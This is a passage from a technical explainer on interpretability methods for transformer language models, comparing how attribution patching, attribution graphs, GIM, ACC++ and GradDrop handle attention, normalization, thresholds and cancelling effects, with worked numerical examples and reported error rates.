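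GIM also addresses an error that makes attribution scores too large. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which can both depend on the same input. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 gives a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180, but the gradient times the change in input is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at this product and at two similar ones. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is crude, since a component may contribute mostly to the query or mostly to the key. This error can't occur in an attribution graph, which has no derivative through the attention score.

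Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the output. They counted a case whenever at least two keys had weights above 0.01 and the derivatives g_j of all such keys were nearly equal. Every input contained cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to get a countable set. On fact-checking prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

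GIM outperformed standard gradients on a circuit-finding benchmark, but Edin and colleagues caution that it assumes any upstream change affects all the interacting attention scores together. When a change affects only one, GIM overstates the effect and the ordinary gradient is more accurate. Some older gradient methods also remove redistribution, by freezing the attention weights, but Edin and colleagues object that this discards potentially crucial information.

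### Prompts on which the graph misses the main step

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that frozen patterns cause the same problem in their own graphs. They chose their main case studies from prompts where attention was not the interesting part of the computation, and they report that freezing makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

One of these is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Small transformers are known to solve such prompts with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current word, in this case the "Sally" after the first "Aunt". In the attribution graph, edges run from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph does not connect the word "Aunt" to the choice of "Sally". Ameisen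 and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this behaviour, so their graph could count as a step backwards.

The other case is a multiple-choice question asking what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues inspected the model by hand and found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial.

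The edges in both graphs are accurate for the frozen network. Once the head attends to "Sally", information about "Sally" does flow along that path. But the answers to these prompts depend on the difference between two positions' attention scores (s in the sigmoid example), and neither graph has an edge into that difference. Attribution patching might do better on the same prompts, but only if the heads involved are not saturated. If an induction head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.998, a gradient taken at that prompt will miss the effect of "Aunt" on attention almost as completely as the graphs do.

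Researchers still fix attention patterns when they build graphs for tasks where attention is likely to matter. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer from documents placed in the prompt and fixes attention patterns at their values from the forward pass. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) criticizes a line of work on feature circuits, including that of Ameisen and colleagues, for treating attention as constant.

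### Attributing scores to pairs of features

Anthropic published an extension in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a raw attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. If x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends and x_k is the stream at the position it attends to, the score is

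x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Sparse autoencoders express each stream as a sum of features plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with constants and errors.

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side, and v_i and v_j are their decoder vectors. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The terms add up exactly to the score, but 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, so users look at the largest terms.

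To know which heads' scores to explain, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. This is hard in a transcoder graph, where an edge can span many layers. With 16 heads in a layer, a gap of three layers already allows 17³ = 4,913 routes, because each layer offers 16 heads and the residual stream. They therefore place features on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. A head's share of an edge from source s to target t is then

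a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × p_h,

where O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices and p_h is its attention weight from t's position to s's.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only from these heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Those features arise through a separate group of heads that carry information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. The attention scores of this second group come mainly from a feature for first names at the attending position and a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the attended position.

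The "Sally" experiment also showed how frozen attention can exaggerate an effect. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head begins to. Later heads cannot compensate this way if their patterns are frozen, so removing a single head's contribution may appear to do more damage than it would in the real model.

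For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice among options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer to that option. The features seem to combine information about 1945 and the end of the war, but how they arise is less clear because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

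Another prompt shows that a graph can mislead even when it has plenty of edges. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed a judgement about whether the statement is plausible, but these features don't explain why the judgements differ. They differ because different heads carry the edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to flip the answer to "No".

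These are a few hand-picked prompts in one model, but each explanation led to an intervention that worked, which is better evidence than a plausible graph alone.

The method explains the attention score but not the attention weight. Suppose B's score is 0 in the sigmoid example and three feature pairs contribute 5, 3 and −2 to A's. The method lists the 5 and the 3 directly, whereas gradients would give about 0.012 and 0.007. Removing the 5 alone lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.731, and removing the 3 alone lowers it to 0.953. Removing both lowers it to 0.119, a much larger drop than the sum of the separate effects. The list doesn't show these effects on the weight because it only covers the scores before the softmax. A pair that adds 5 to the scores of both A and B would also look important at each position but leave the weights unchanged.

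Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a pattern may require knowing why a head did not attend elsewhere. Their method does give negative contributions and contributions at other positions, but a person has to find the ones that matter. Other parts of the calculation remain linear or fixed:

- Where the model normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys, the method linearizes that step.
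- Each head's share of an edge uses the attention weight observed on the prompt, so the edges themselves still assume a frozen pattern.
- Without transcoders, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the estimates for them may hold only very close to the prompt.
- Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys. The decomposition needs adapting for them, since part of the score then comes from positions rather than features.

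The number of pairs is also a practical obstacle. One proposal, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), is to train GPT-2 further so that most attention weights are zero. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The explanation describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, leave the model unchanged and look for a few interpretable directions in which queries and keys line up. They still describe the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

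### Explaining the attention weight itself

ACC++, a method from Boston University, keeps the softmax in the calculation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use it to find which earlier components caused a given head to attend from one token to another. The method needs a single forward pass of the original model and doesn't require transcoders or a second prompt.

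The program first splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components. It then uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, to break the head's query-key matrix into paired directions. Each component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The program scores each candidate with integrated gradients, computed on the attention weight after the softmax. It removes candidates in order of score, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation, and the program then repeats these steps on the heads that produced them.

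With the earlier contributions of 5, 3 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the program would first remove the 5, which leaves the weight at 0.731, then remove the 3, which lowers it to 0.119, and stop. The explanation includes both signals, although removing either one alone would leave the weight above the threshold. Because every step uses the full softmax, a signal that raises all the scores equally gets no credit.

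An earlier version of the method, ACC, used a linear stand-in for the attention weight, and its circuits were much larger. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average circuit in Google's Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections with ACC to 87 and 215 with the newer version. In GPT-2 Small it shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154. Franco and colleagues attribute part of the excess to spurious components that the linear stand-in let through. They also changed how the program defines candidates, so the different treatment of the softmax doesn't explain the whole reduction. Unlike the linear approximations in the examples above, which missed components, this one appears to have added components that the attention didn't depend on.

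The explanations can distinguish mechanisms that a list of heads would combine. In GPT-2 Small, the same head copies the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause. When the name comes second, the head responds to a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair, but it relies on more general cues about repeated structure when the name comes first. A language model wrote the labels, and only 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted.

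ACC++ can find that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but it does not trace what caused the layer to write it. Franco and colleagues set the threshold by a rule of thumb, separately for each model and dataset. The method also measures changes in attention weights, which may not change the head's output. In the example with two keys of equal value, removing a signal could push one key's weight below the threshold while the output stayed the same. Franco and colleagues therefore also tested how removing signals affected performance on the names task, and often found a measurable effect.

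## Normalization, thresholds and interactions

A transformer also rescales the residual stream before every layer and switches neurons on and off. Both operations can make a linear estimate wrong even when no attention weight changes.

### Normalization

Take again the simplified normalization that divides the stream x = (3, 4) by its length, 5. Let the metric be the first normalized number, 3/5 = 0.6. Deleting one of the two numbers gives these results:

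| Change | True effect | Frozen length | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 3 | −0.600 | −0.600 | −0.384 |
| Remove the 4 | +0.400 | 0 | +0.384 |

Freezing the length gives the exact effect of removing the 3, because zero divided by any length is zero. It fails for the 4, which affects the first normalized number only through the length. The gradient accounts for the change in length. Its slopes are 1/5 − 3²/5³ = 0.128 for the 3 and −(3 × 4)/5³ = −0.096 for the 4, and multiplying them by −3 and −4 gives the estimates in the table. The estimate for the 4 is nearly right, but the estimate for the 3 misses more than a third of the effect. Removing the 3 shortens the vector, and the gradient estimate includes a partial offset for dividing by a smaller length. The actual offset is zero because the number being divided is zero.

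The two gradient estimates sum to zero, and the same happens with any vector. Multiplying x by a positive constant c doesn't change x divided by its length, so any metric f that depends only on the normalized vector satisfies f(cx) = f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = 0.

The left side is gradient times activation, summed over the elements of x. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the components' scores also sum to zero. (Real models add a small constant to the denominator, which moves the sum very slightly away from zero.)

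At the final normalization, the scores for the direct contributions of the embedding and all the layers therefore sum to zero, however confident the model is in its answer. The whole final stream also scores zero, even though removing it would eliminate the answer. With the length frozen, the contributions to a logit sum to that logit, as in the example, where the 3 and the 4 contribute 0.6 and 0. A user can read these contributions as shares of the output, which would make no sense for the ordinary gradient scores.

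In a real model, a single component usually has little effect on the length of the residual stream. If its output is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it, removing the component shortens the stream by about 0.5%, which makes every logit about 0.5% larger in magnitude. That adds 0.1 to a logit of 20 but only 0.01 to a difference of 2 between two logits, so freezing the length causes less error when the metric is a logit difference.

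Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models, including their own 18-layer one, the length of the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. They cite a conjecture that this growth makes room for new information. A layer can write new content at a larger magnitude, and normalization then shrinks the old content, so the layer doesn't have to subtract it. The new content acts like the 4 in the example. An attribution graph has no edge for this shrinking, while a gradient includes it to first order.

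In attribution patching, the replacement activation may point in a new direction but have about the same length. Nanda therefore recommended freezing the normalization denominator when patching large parts such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues used a toy model that only divides a vector by its length to work out when this helps. If the base vector is (1, 0) and the replacement is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1, so normalization changes neither. The frozen estimate is exact, while the linearized estimate is (1, 0.8), an error of 0.4. If the replacement is (1.1, 0), the normalized vector stays at (1, 0), so the linearized estimate is exact and the frozen one is off by 0.1.

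In this toy model, freezing has the smaller error whenever the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It mostly has the larger error when the replacement is close to the original. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing probably helps with patches to the whole stream and is generally unhelpful for single heads and neurons, but they did not test this on a language model. Attribution graphs freeze the denominator for single features, where the gradient is the better choice according to this analysis. The error is still small in absolute terms if the feature is a small part of the stream.

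### Neurons that start switched off

A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a patch to an earlier component raises a ReLU neuron's pre-activation from −1 to 2. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates zero effect through this neuron. An attribution graph for the base prompt also misses the effect if the corresponding transcoder feature is inactive, because only active features become nodes. Both methods also produce false negatives when an attention weight is saturated.

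Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as GELU. A GELU neuron's output would rise from −0.16 to 1.95 in this example. Its slope at −1 is slightly negative, so the gradient estimate of the change is −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

Taking the gradient at the other prompt turns the false negative into an overestimate. The ReLU neuron's pre-activation then falls from 2 to −1 and its output falls from 2 to 0, but the gradient estimate is a drop of 3.

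Attribution patching can still find a ReLU neuron that is off in the base run when it is applied to the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues do, because the gradient then doesn't pass through the ReLU. The neuron can therefore get a high score while the earlier components that would switch it on get zero. Gradient times activation misses even the neuron, because its activation in the base run is zero.

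Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for the effect of one component on one later neuron, similar to their correction for queries and keys. Their method estimates the change in the neuron's pre-activation linearly, applies the nonlinear function exactly, and uses the gradient only after that point. In the example, it would estimate a rise of 3 in the pre-activation and get the correct output of 2.

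### Features that matter because they are off

Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depends on features being inactive. Features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question or makes up an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

A standard attribution graph includes only active features, so it can't show one feature switching another off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of zero and receives 3 from other inputs and −4 from a feature for a familiar name. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is off, and the graph omits both the feature and the −4 edge. On a prompt with an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" feature has a pre-activation of 3 and appears in the graph, but the familiar-name feature is off, so the −4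 edge is missing again.

Ameisen and colleagues identified the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. A user who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but this requires a hypothesis, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the ability to explore a prompt without one as a main benefit of their method.

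They suggest that a program could also look for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the familiar-name feature raises the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation from −1 to 3, so the search would find it. If two features each contributed −4, the pre-activation would be −5, and removing either one would only raise it to −1, so the search would miss the "can't answer" feature.

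An attribution graph can show suppression of an output as a negative edge into its logit, which has a value whether it is high or low. The graph can't show suppression that keeps a feature below its threshold, because that feature has no node. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and automatically groups neurons with similar roles. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the system labelled one group as suppressing the names of southern capitals. Setting these neurons to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.

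Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Two features can have a large virtual weight that never affects the model because they are never active together. To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight V(s→t) by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active at once:

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] × V(s→t).

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features and E is the average over the data. If s always switches t off, the product a_s a_t is always zero, so the result is zero however strong the suppression is. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly. They also warn that removing an active feature can switch on inactive parts of the model, which may counteract the removal and make its real effect smaller than the graph suggests.

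### Two inputs at once

Neurons and features usually add several inputs before applying a threshold, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose two components have outputs a and b, both equal to 1. The table compares two possible metrics. The function min(1, a + b) rises with the sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat.

| Metric | Parts removed | True effect | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
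| 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | One | −1 | −2 |
| 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | Both | −1 | −4 |
| min(1, a + b) | One | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | Both | −1 | 0 |

Both metrics equal 1 before any removal. The ReLU metric is above zero only when the sum exceeds 1.5, which requires both components, so removing either one reduces it from 1 to 0. The slope is 2 for each component, which makes the linear estimate twice the true effect. For removing both together, the estimate is four times too large, because a linear method adds the two separate estimates even though removing one component already reduces the metric to 0.

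An attribution graph divides this output differently. Suppose ReLU(a + b − 1.5) is a feature that adds twice its activation to a logit. Its activation is 0.5, so its edge to the logit is 1, and removing the feature lowers the logit by the same amount. The edges from a and b to the feature are equal, and the pruning calculation assigns each component half of the feature's influence, but removing either component removes the feature's whole contribution.

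Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using features that are active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Reversing the sign of the features for either final digit suppressed this whole route to the last digit of the sum, but left a parallel route that tracks the sum's rough size mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

The model needs features for particular combinations of digits because a single feature can't recognize a sum in general. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), where x and y are the two numbers being added. Then

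h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each digit and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those sums use the same four contributions, although neither equals 5. The model avoids this problem by first computing features for specific pairs of digits, so interactions between digits are a normal part of how it adds.

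The metric min(1, a + b) behaves like the OR gate discussed earlier. Its gradients and second derivatives are all zero at this point, so adding the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion would not reveal the interaction.

Researchers usually judge attribution patching by comparing its scores with those from activation patching of one part at a time. That comparison misses the error here, because the scores match perfectly even though neither method detects that the output depends on the pair. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own tests. When later components compensate for a patch, activation patching lowers the score of the patched part, which could produce false negatives that their comparison doesn't count.

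Patching parts in groups can reveal such dependence, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 2.7 billion parts in the Chinchilla example make about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. One of the alternatives that Kramár and colleagues compare with attribution patching uses random groups instead. Each part joins a group with probability p, and a part's score is the average effect of the groups that include it minus the average effect of the groups that don't. If parts interact only in pairs, the expected score of part n is

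I(n) + p Σ_{m≠n} σ_{nm},

where I(n) is the effect of patching n alone and σ_{nm} is its interaction with part m. For min(1, a + b) the interaction is −1, so a and b each have an expected score of −p.

Kramár and colleagues treat the interaction term as a bias because they want to recover the effect of each part alone. They used 0.01 and 0.03 for p because larger values consistently did worse. Someone looking for redundant parts would want a larger p. At p = 0.5, a and b would each score −0.5 and stand out clearly, although the scores would also include interactions with every other part.

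### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by writing to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. These effects often have opposite signs. Suppose a component's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, so patching it changes the metric by 1. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. The 10% error in the indirect effect becomes a 90% error in the total, because the indirect effect is nine times as large as the total.

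Kramár and colleagues found false negatives that fit this description among neurons in Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Their remedy, GradDrop, estimates each component's effect repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. For layer ℓ, the program sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and computes attribution patching scores for every component. This removes all paths that pass through the layer. In a model with L layers, a component's final score is

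(1 / (L − 1)) Σ_ℓ |Î_ℓ|,

where Î_ℓ is the estimate with layer ℓ blocked. The formula divides by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the component above is in layer 1 of a four-layer network and its indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 leaves the direct effect of 10, blocking layer 2 or layer 4 leaves the estimate at 0.1, and blocking layer 1 gives 0. The score is (10 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 3.4. In a 36-layer network with the same two paths, it would be (10 + 34 × 0.1) / 35 = 0.38. Both scores are well above the original 0.1, so the component moves up the ranking, but neither is a good estimate of the true effect of 1.

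Blocking each layer in turn takes L extra backward passes for a model with L layers. Blocking a layer doesn't change the gradients in the layers after it, so a program can reuse them. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this reduces the extra computation to (L + 1)/2 passes, or 18.5 passes for 36 layers.

To check that cancellation had caused the false negatives, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio far above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect is −11.2 times the total, so overstating the indirect effect by 9% would bring the estimated total close to zero. The neuron with a ratio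 of 0 has no direct effect, and the ratio can't show whether two of its indirect effects cancel each other. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

GradDrop can also give a high score to a component whose effects really cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −10, patching the component does nothing, but blocking the layer on the indirect path leaves the direct effect of 10. Kramár and colleagues argue that large overestimates should be rare because they require a lot of cancellation. They also suggest that GradDrop may partly make up for a weakness of activation patching by finding components even when later layers hide their effects.

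Averaging over many pairs of prompts reduces the benefit, because a component's effects may nearly cancel on one pair but not on another. Effects can also cancel between pairs, so a component that raises the metric by 2 on one pair and lowers it by 2 on another has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates.

Attribution graphs handle cancellation better when the competing paths run through different features. A path that adds 10 and a path that subtracts 9.9 then have separate edges, and pruning tends to keep both because it ignores sign. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the version of their method that scores individual connections. But an attribution graph sums all the paths that run only through attention heads into a single edge, where effects can still cancel.

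### Neurons that depend on distant tokens

Researchers often label a neuron or feature by looking at the words around the token where it is most active. Arora and colleagues tested whether this nearby text is enough to explain MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They call dependence on more distant text "non-locality", which refers to distance in tokens, not to the error of a linear approximation.

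The experiment ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents and examined 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer. For the 20 passages on which each neuron was most active, it measured how much of the neuron's activation came from each earlier token. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and nearby text explained less and less in later layers.

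In a second experiment, on 100 documents, Arora and colleagues calculated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the logit of the correct next token and recorded the position of the top neuron in each layer. In the first layer, the top neuron was at an earlier token than the prediction more than half the time. The distances were greatest in the early layers, which is plausible because a neuron's output can reach another position only through a later attention layer.

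Both experiments measure attribution in a linearized network, without interventions. Arora and colleagues use relevance patching, which treats nonlinear functions as constant multipliers and stops gradients through queries and keys. The method therefore assigns no attribution to nearby words for helping to form the queries that make heads attend to distant text, so the results may understate how much neurons depend on nearby text.

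They also left out the beginning-of-text token because it received most of the attribution in later layers. They suspect this is related to attention sinks, a known pattern in which attention heads put much of their weight on the first token. Gradient times activation can assign a large share of the attribution even to a token that is the same in every prompt, whereas attribution patching between two prompts would give the beginning-of-text token a score of exactly zero.

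## How far attribution patching is from real interventions

The apparent accuracy of attribution patching depends heavily on how researchers compare its scores with the results of activation patching.

### What to compare

Suppose five parts of a network have the true effects below, and two methods estimate them.

| Part | True effect | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
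| B | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | −2.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

Method X estimates every effect at 30% of its true size, so it ranks the parts correctly. Method Y is exact for four parts but misses the second most important one. Y has a lower average absolute error, 0.6 against 1.47, but X is better for finding the important parts.

Four measurements separate these cases:

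- The signed error is the estimate minus the true effect. It shows whether a method tends to exaggerate effects, shrink them or reverse their sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the parts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Ranking by absolute size, X has a τ of 1 and Y has 0.4.
- The error on the largest effects covers only the parts that matter most. Most parts of a real network have effects near zero, so an average over all of them can look excellent while the few important estimates are poor.
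- Missed parts are the false negatives. A useful way to count them is to ask how far down the method's list a user must go to find them.

The Pearson correlation r and its square R² measure how closely the points follow a straight line of any slope. X would score 1 on both, so a high correlation doesn't show that the sizes are right.

### Poor estimates that still recovered circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports an early test of this kind. It used attribution patching to score every connection between components, kept the highest-scoring ones, and checked them against circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks. The baseline was ACDC, an algorithm that prunes a network's connections using real activation patching. Attribution patching separated circuit connections from the rest better than ACDC on two of the three tasks and on average.

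The estimates themselves were poor. On one task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, the paper plotted the estimated effects of connections against their real effects and found an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope doesn't support that reading. If this is an ordinary least-squares fit, R² is the product of two slopes, one for predicting real effects from estimates and one for predicting estimates from real effects. The second slope is therefore 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, and by the same reasoning, the real effects would be about twice as large as the estimates. Both slopes are low because the points are so scattered. The correlation is √0.27 = 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means the two sets of scores have almost the same spread.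 The evidence of exaggeration is better for a few outlying connections, which show the levelling-off curve described earlier.

Scores this rough can still be used to find a circuit because its connections only need to score further from zero than the others. On the names task (completing sentences like the one about John and Mary), only six connections outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Circuits found by hand are also imperfect, as noted in the paper, so agreement with them is an imprecise test of accuracy.

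The paper also identifies a metric for which attribution patching fails completely. KL divergence, the metric recommended for ACDC, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching from that run would therefore give every part of the network a score of zero.

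### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues assumed that users would check the top of the list with real patches. They judged methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the K parts with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. If the three most important parts come 1st, 2nd and 40th on a method's list, verifying all three takes 40 forward passes plus the compute for the estimates, while a perfect list would take three.

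The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching parts in random order, in random groups and in fixed blocks. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a carefully matched pair of prompts. Finding 90% of the top parts instead of all of them took less compute, because a small minority of badly ranked parts accounted for much of the total.

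This measure rewards a method like X in the table, because it takes no account of wrong sizes and barely penalizes inflated scores.

### Putting a limit on what the list missed

A user who has verified the top of the list still doesn't know whether something important lies below it. Kramár and colleagues offer a way to limit how large a missed effect could be, using the random groups described earlier. The procedure is as follows:

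1. Set aside the top parts on the list, for example the top 1,024, for individual patching.
2. Patch many random groups of the remaining parts, putting each part into a group with a small probability such as 0.01 and drawing a new pair of prompts each time if there are several.
3. For each part, compare the average change with and without it in the group, and calculate the standard error of the difference.
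4. Choose a confidence level and find the smallest effect size that the data rule out for every remaining part.

The last step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ. Rearranging the test gives the limit directly:

θ = max_n ( |D_n| + t\* · SE_n ).

Here D_n is the difference between the two averages for part n, SE_n is its standard error, and t\* is the critical value of the t-distribution for the chosen confidence level. Suppose that after 10,000 runs, a part has been in 100 groups and has a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. At 99% confidence t\* is about 2.36, so its limit is 0.02 + 2.36 × 0.03 = 0.09. If no other part has a higher limit, the user can be 99% confident that nothing left on the list has an effect above 0.09. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the limit to about 0.055.

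Testing millions of parts at once doesn't require a stricter threshold, because the limit is wrong only if it falls below the largest remaining effect. This can happen only if the individual limit for the part with that effect is too low, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

One demonstration had a large missed effect, and the limit approached the size of that effect fairly early. Another had no large missed effect, and the limit kept falling with more runs. With many pairs of prompts, the whole procedure took much less computation than patching 1,024 parts on every pair.

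The limit applies to the average signed effect, so it can't detect effects that cancel between prompts. The test also assumes that effects within a group roughly add up and that the changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the normality assumption mostly reasonable on inspection. They suggest a bootstrap (resampling the data) for users who want a more reliable test and have enough compute.

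### Errors on the heads that matter most

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors directly in seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides the names task, they used short factual prompts and Greater-Than, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For each setting, they took the five attention heads with the largest real effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of the real effects. For the top two parts in the table above, this measure would give 41% for method X and 25% for method Y.

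These are their results for uncorrected attribution patching, on 35 to 280 prompts per setting:

| Model | Names | Greater-Than | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Factual prompts gave the largest error in every model that Zhang and Wang tested on them, and the larger Gemma had a larger error than the smaller one. The way they altered the prompts may partly explain the differences between tasks. The names task swaps one name for another, while the other two tasks replace the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary, which can push activations further from their normal values than changing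 a name does.

The 7.4% is the least reliable figure in the table. According to a note beside it, Greater-Than needs the two-digit year as a single token, but Gemma's tokenizer splits it, so most of the other methods have no result for this setting. The note does not explain how attribution patching produced one. The task description is also puzzling, because position 3 in the example sentence is a word near "lasted", not the year. Without this entry, the lowest error is 14.8%.

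As in the invented example, a larger size error did not always mean a worse ranking. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's score over the prompts and compared the rankings. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the size error was 51.7% and Kendall's τ was 0.72, so 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the size error was 22.3% and τ was 0.35, so about 68% of pairs were in the right order.

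Averaging over prompts makes the rankings look better than they are on a single prompt. On individual factual prompts, the top five heads by attribution patching included on average 31% of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in Gemma-2-2B. The overlap on the names task was 78% to 88%. A user studying why a model recalled a particular fact would therefore often start with the wrong heads.

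Zhang and Wang also report the median relative error over all parts of each type, not just the largest:

| Type of part | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4–7% |
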